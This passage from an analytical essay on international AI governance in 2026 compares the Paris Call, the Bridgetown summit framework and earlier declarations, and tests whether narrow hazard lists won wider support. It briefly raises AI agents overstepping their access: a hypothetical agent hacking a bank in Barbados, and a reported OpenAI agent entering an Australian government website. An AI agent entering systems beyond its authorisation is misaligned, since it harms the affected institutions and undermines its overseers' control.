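| Japan | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part | No stated reason in the press accounts; she stressed that states could monitor models in different ways |
| United States | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part | No stated reason in the press accounts; Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in September |
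| China | Not on the Élysée's list of participants | No stated reason in the press accounts; Fu had criticised exclusive technology groups in September |

Takaichi's remark could reflect wariness of a single common framework, but it may simply describe Japan's policy. She also offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, so Japan was not refusing to cooperate. The American case is clearer, since President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Al Bayan also reports that no EU officials took part, although the Commission had signed the September call.

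### Bridgetown on 23 November

The UN and Barbados took a broader approach two weeks later. In Bridgetown, António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to see this through.

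Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists six elements of the proposed framework: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that have to implement the framework. Only the fifth is specifically about the most advanced systems. Gill describes the framework as a structure on which countries could build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also rejected a single model for every country in his opening speech and asked for comparable assessments and common terms.

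Guterres spoke most forcefully about concentration of power, but the six elements don't include it. Transparency and outside evaluation might restrain a powerful company a little, but neither would reduce its market share or a government's dependence on it. The Bridgetown proposal doesn't yet give officials a way to address this hazard.

Mottley was more specific. When an interviewer asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have an off-switch for the laboratory's models, she said yes to both and wanted the switch to be a condition of purchase. The hack would be a cyberattack or a loss of control, which belongs on the narrowest list of frontier risks, but her remedy concerns a small customer's power over a large supplier. Barbados alone probably couldn't impose such a condition, because a laboratory could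 decline to sell there. Macron proposed a stronger condition in his video message, reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which would require companies to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets.

The summit devoted a second round table to access, inclusion and languages. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that AI was sometimes moving faster than safety but argued that it had to spread faster in the global South. Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the closing statement.

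The organisers left military AI out of even this broad agenda, although Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung reports no evidence of commitments from either government.

### Whether narrow lists won wider support

If narrow lists were easier to agree on, the texts with the shortest lists should have the most signatories. They don't.

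| Text | Hazards | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Mainly misuse and control, with some wider concerns | 28 countries, including the United States and China |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Broad | 61 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September 2026 | No list | 20 states and the Commission on 21 September; 32 and the Commission by the eve of Bridgetown |
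| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyber, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse; loss of control | 6 states on 9 November; 17 by the eve of Bridgetown; 18 leaders on 23 November, by Macron's count |

The comparison is rough. The British government invited only a limited number of countries to Bletchley, so 28 was close to the maximum possible. The Paris Call had been open for two weeks when Macron gave his last figure, whereas the Norwegian and Finnish call had been open for two months and started in a week when most leaders were already in New York. The 2025 declaration also committed its signatories to very little. A government may sign a general statement about inclusive AI more readily than a promise to clarify liability for cross-border damage, regardless of how many hazards each covers.

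The two countries that matter most for a frontier list didn't behave as the argument for narrowness predicts either. The United States signed the narrow Bletchley text in 2023 under President Biden, refused the broad text in 2025 under President Trump, and was not among the first signatories of either call in 2026. A change of government explains this better than the length of the lists. China signed both the 2023 and 2025 texts but was absent from the launch of both 2026 calls. In September it complained about who sets the terms.

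On this evidence, narrow lists of dangers have not had wider support than broad ones. It would be no safer to claim that broad lists get more support, since that would rest mainly on one declaration that required little of its signatories. Support seems to depend more on what governments have to give up, and to whom, than on how many dangers a text lists.

Amodei could cite one result in his favour. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported in September that Washington and Beijing had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to Axios, the American government announced such a channel after Trump and Xi Jinping met. This is a much smaller commitment than any in the four texts, and it creates no institution above the two states, which probably made it acceptable to both. It also leaves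 out all other countries, including Australia, whose prime minister says that an OpenAI agent entered a government website in June.
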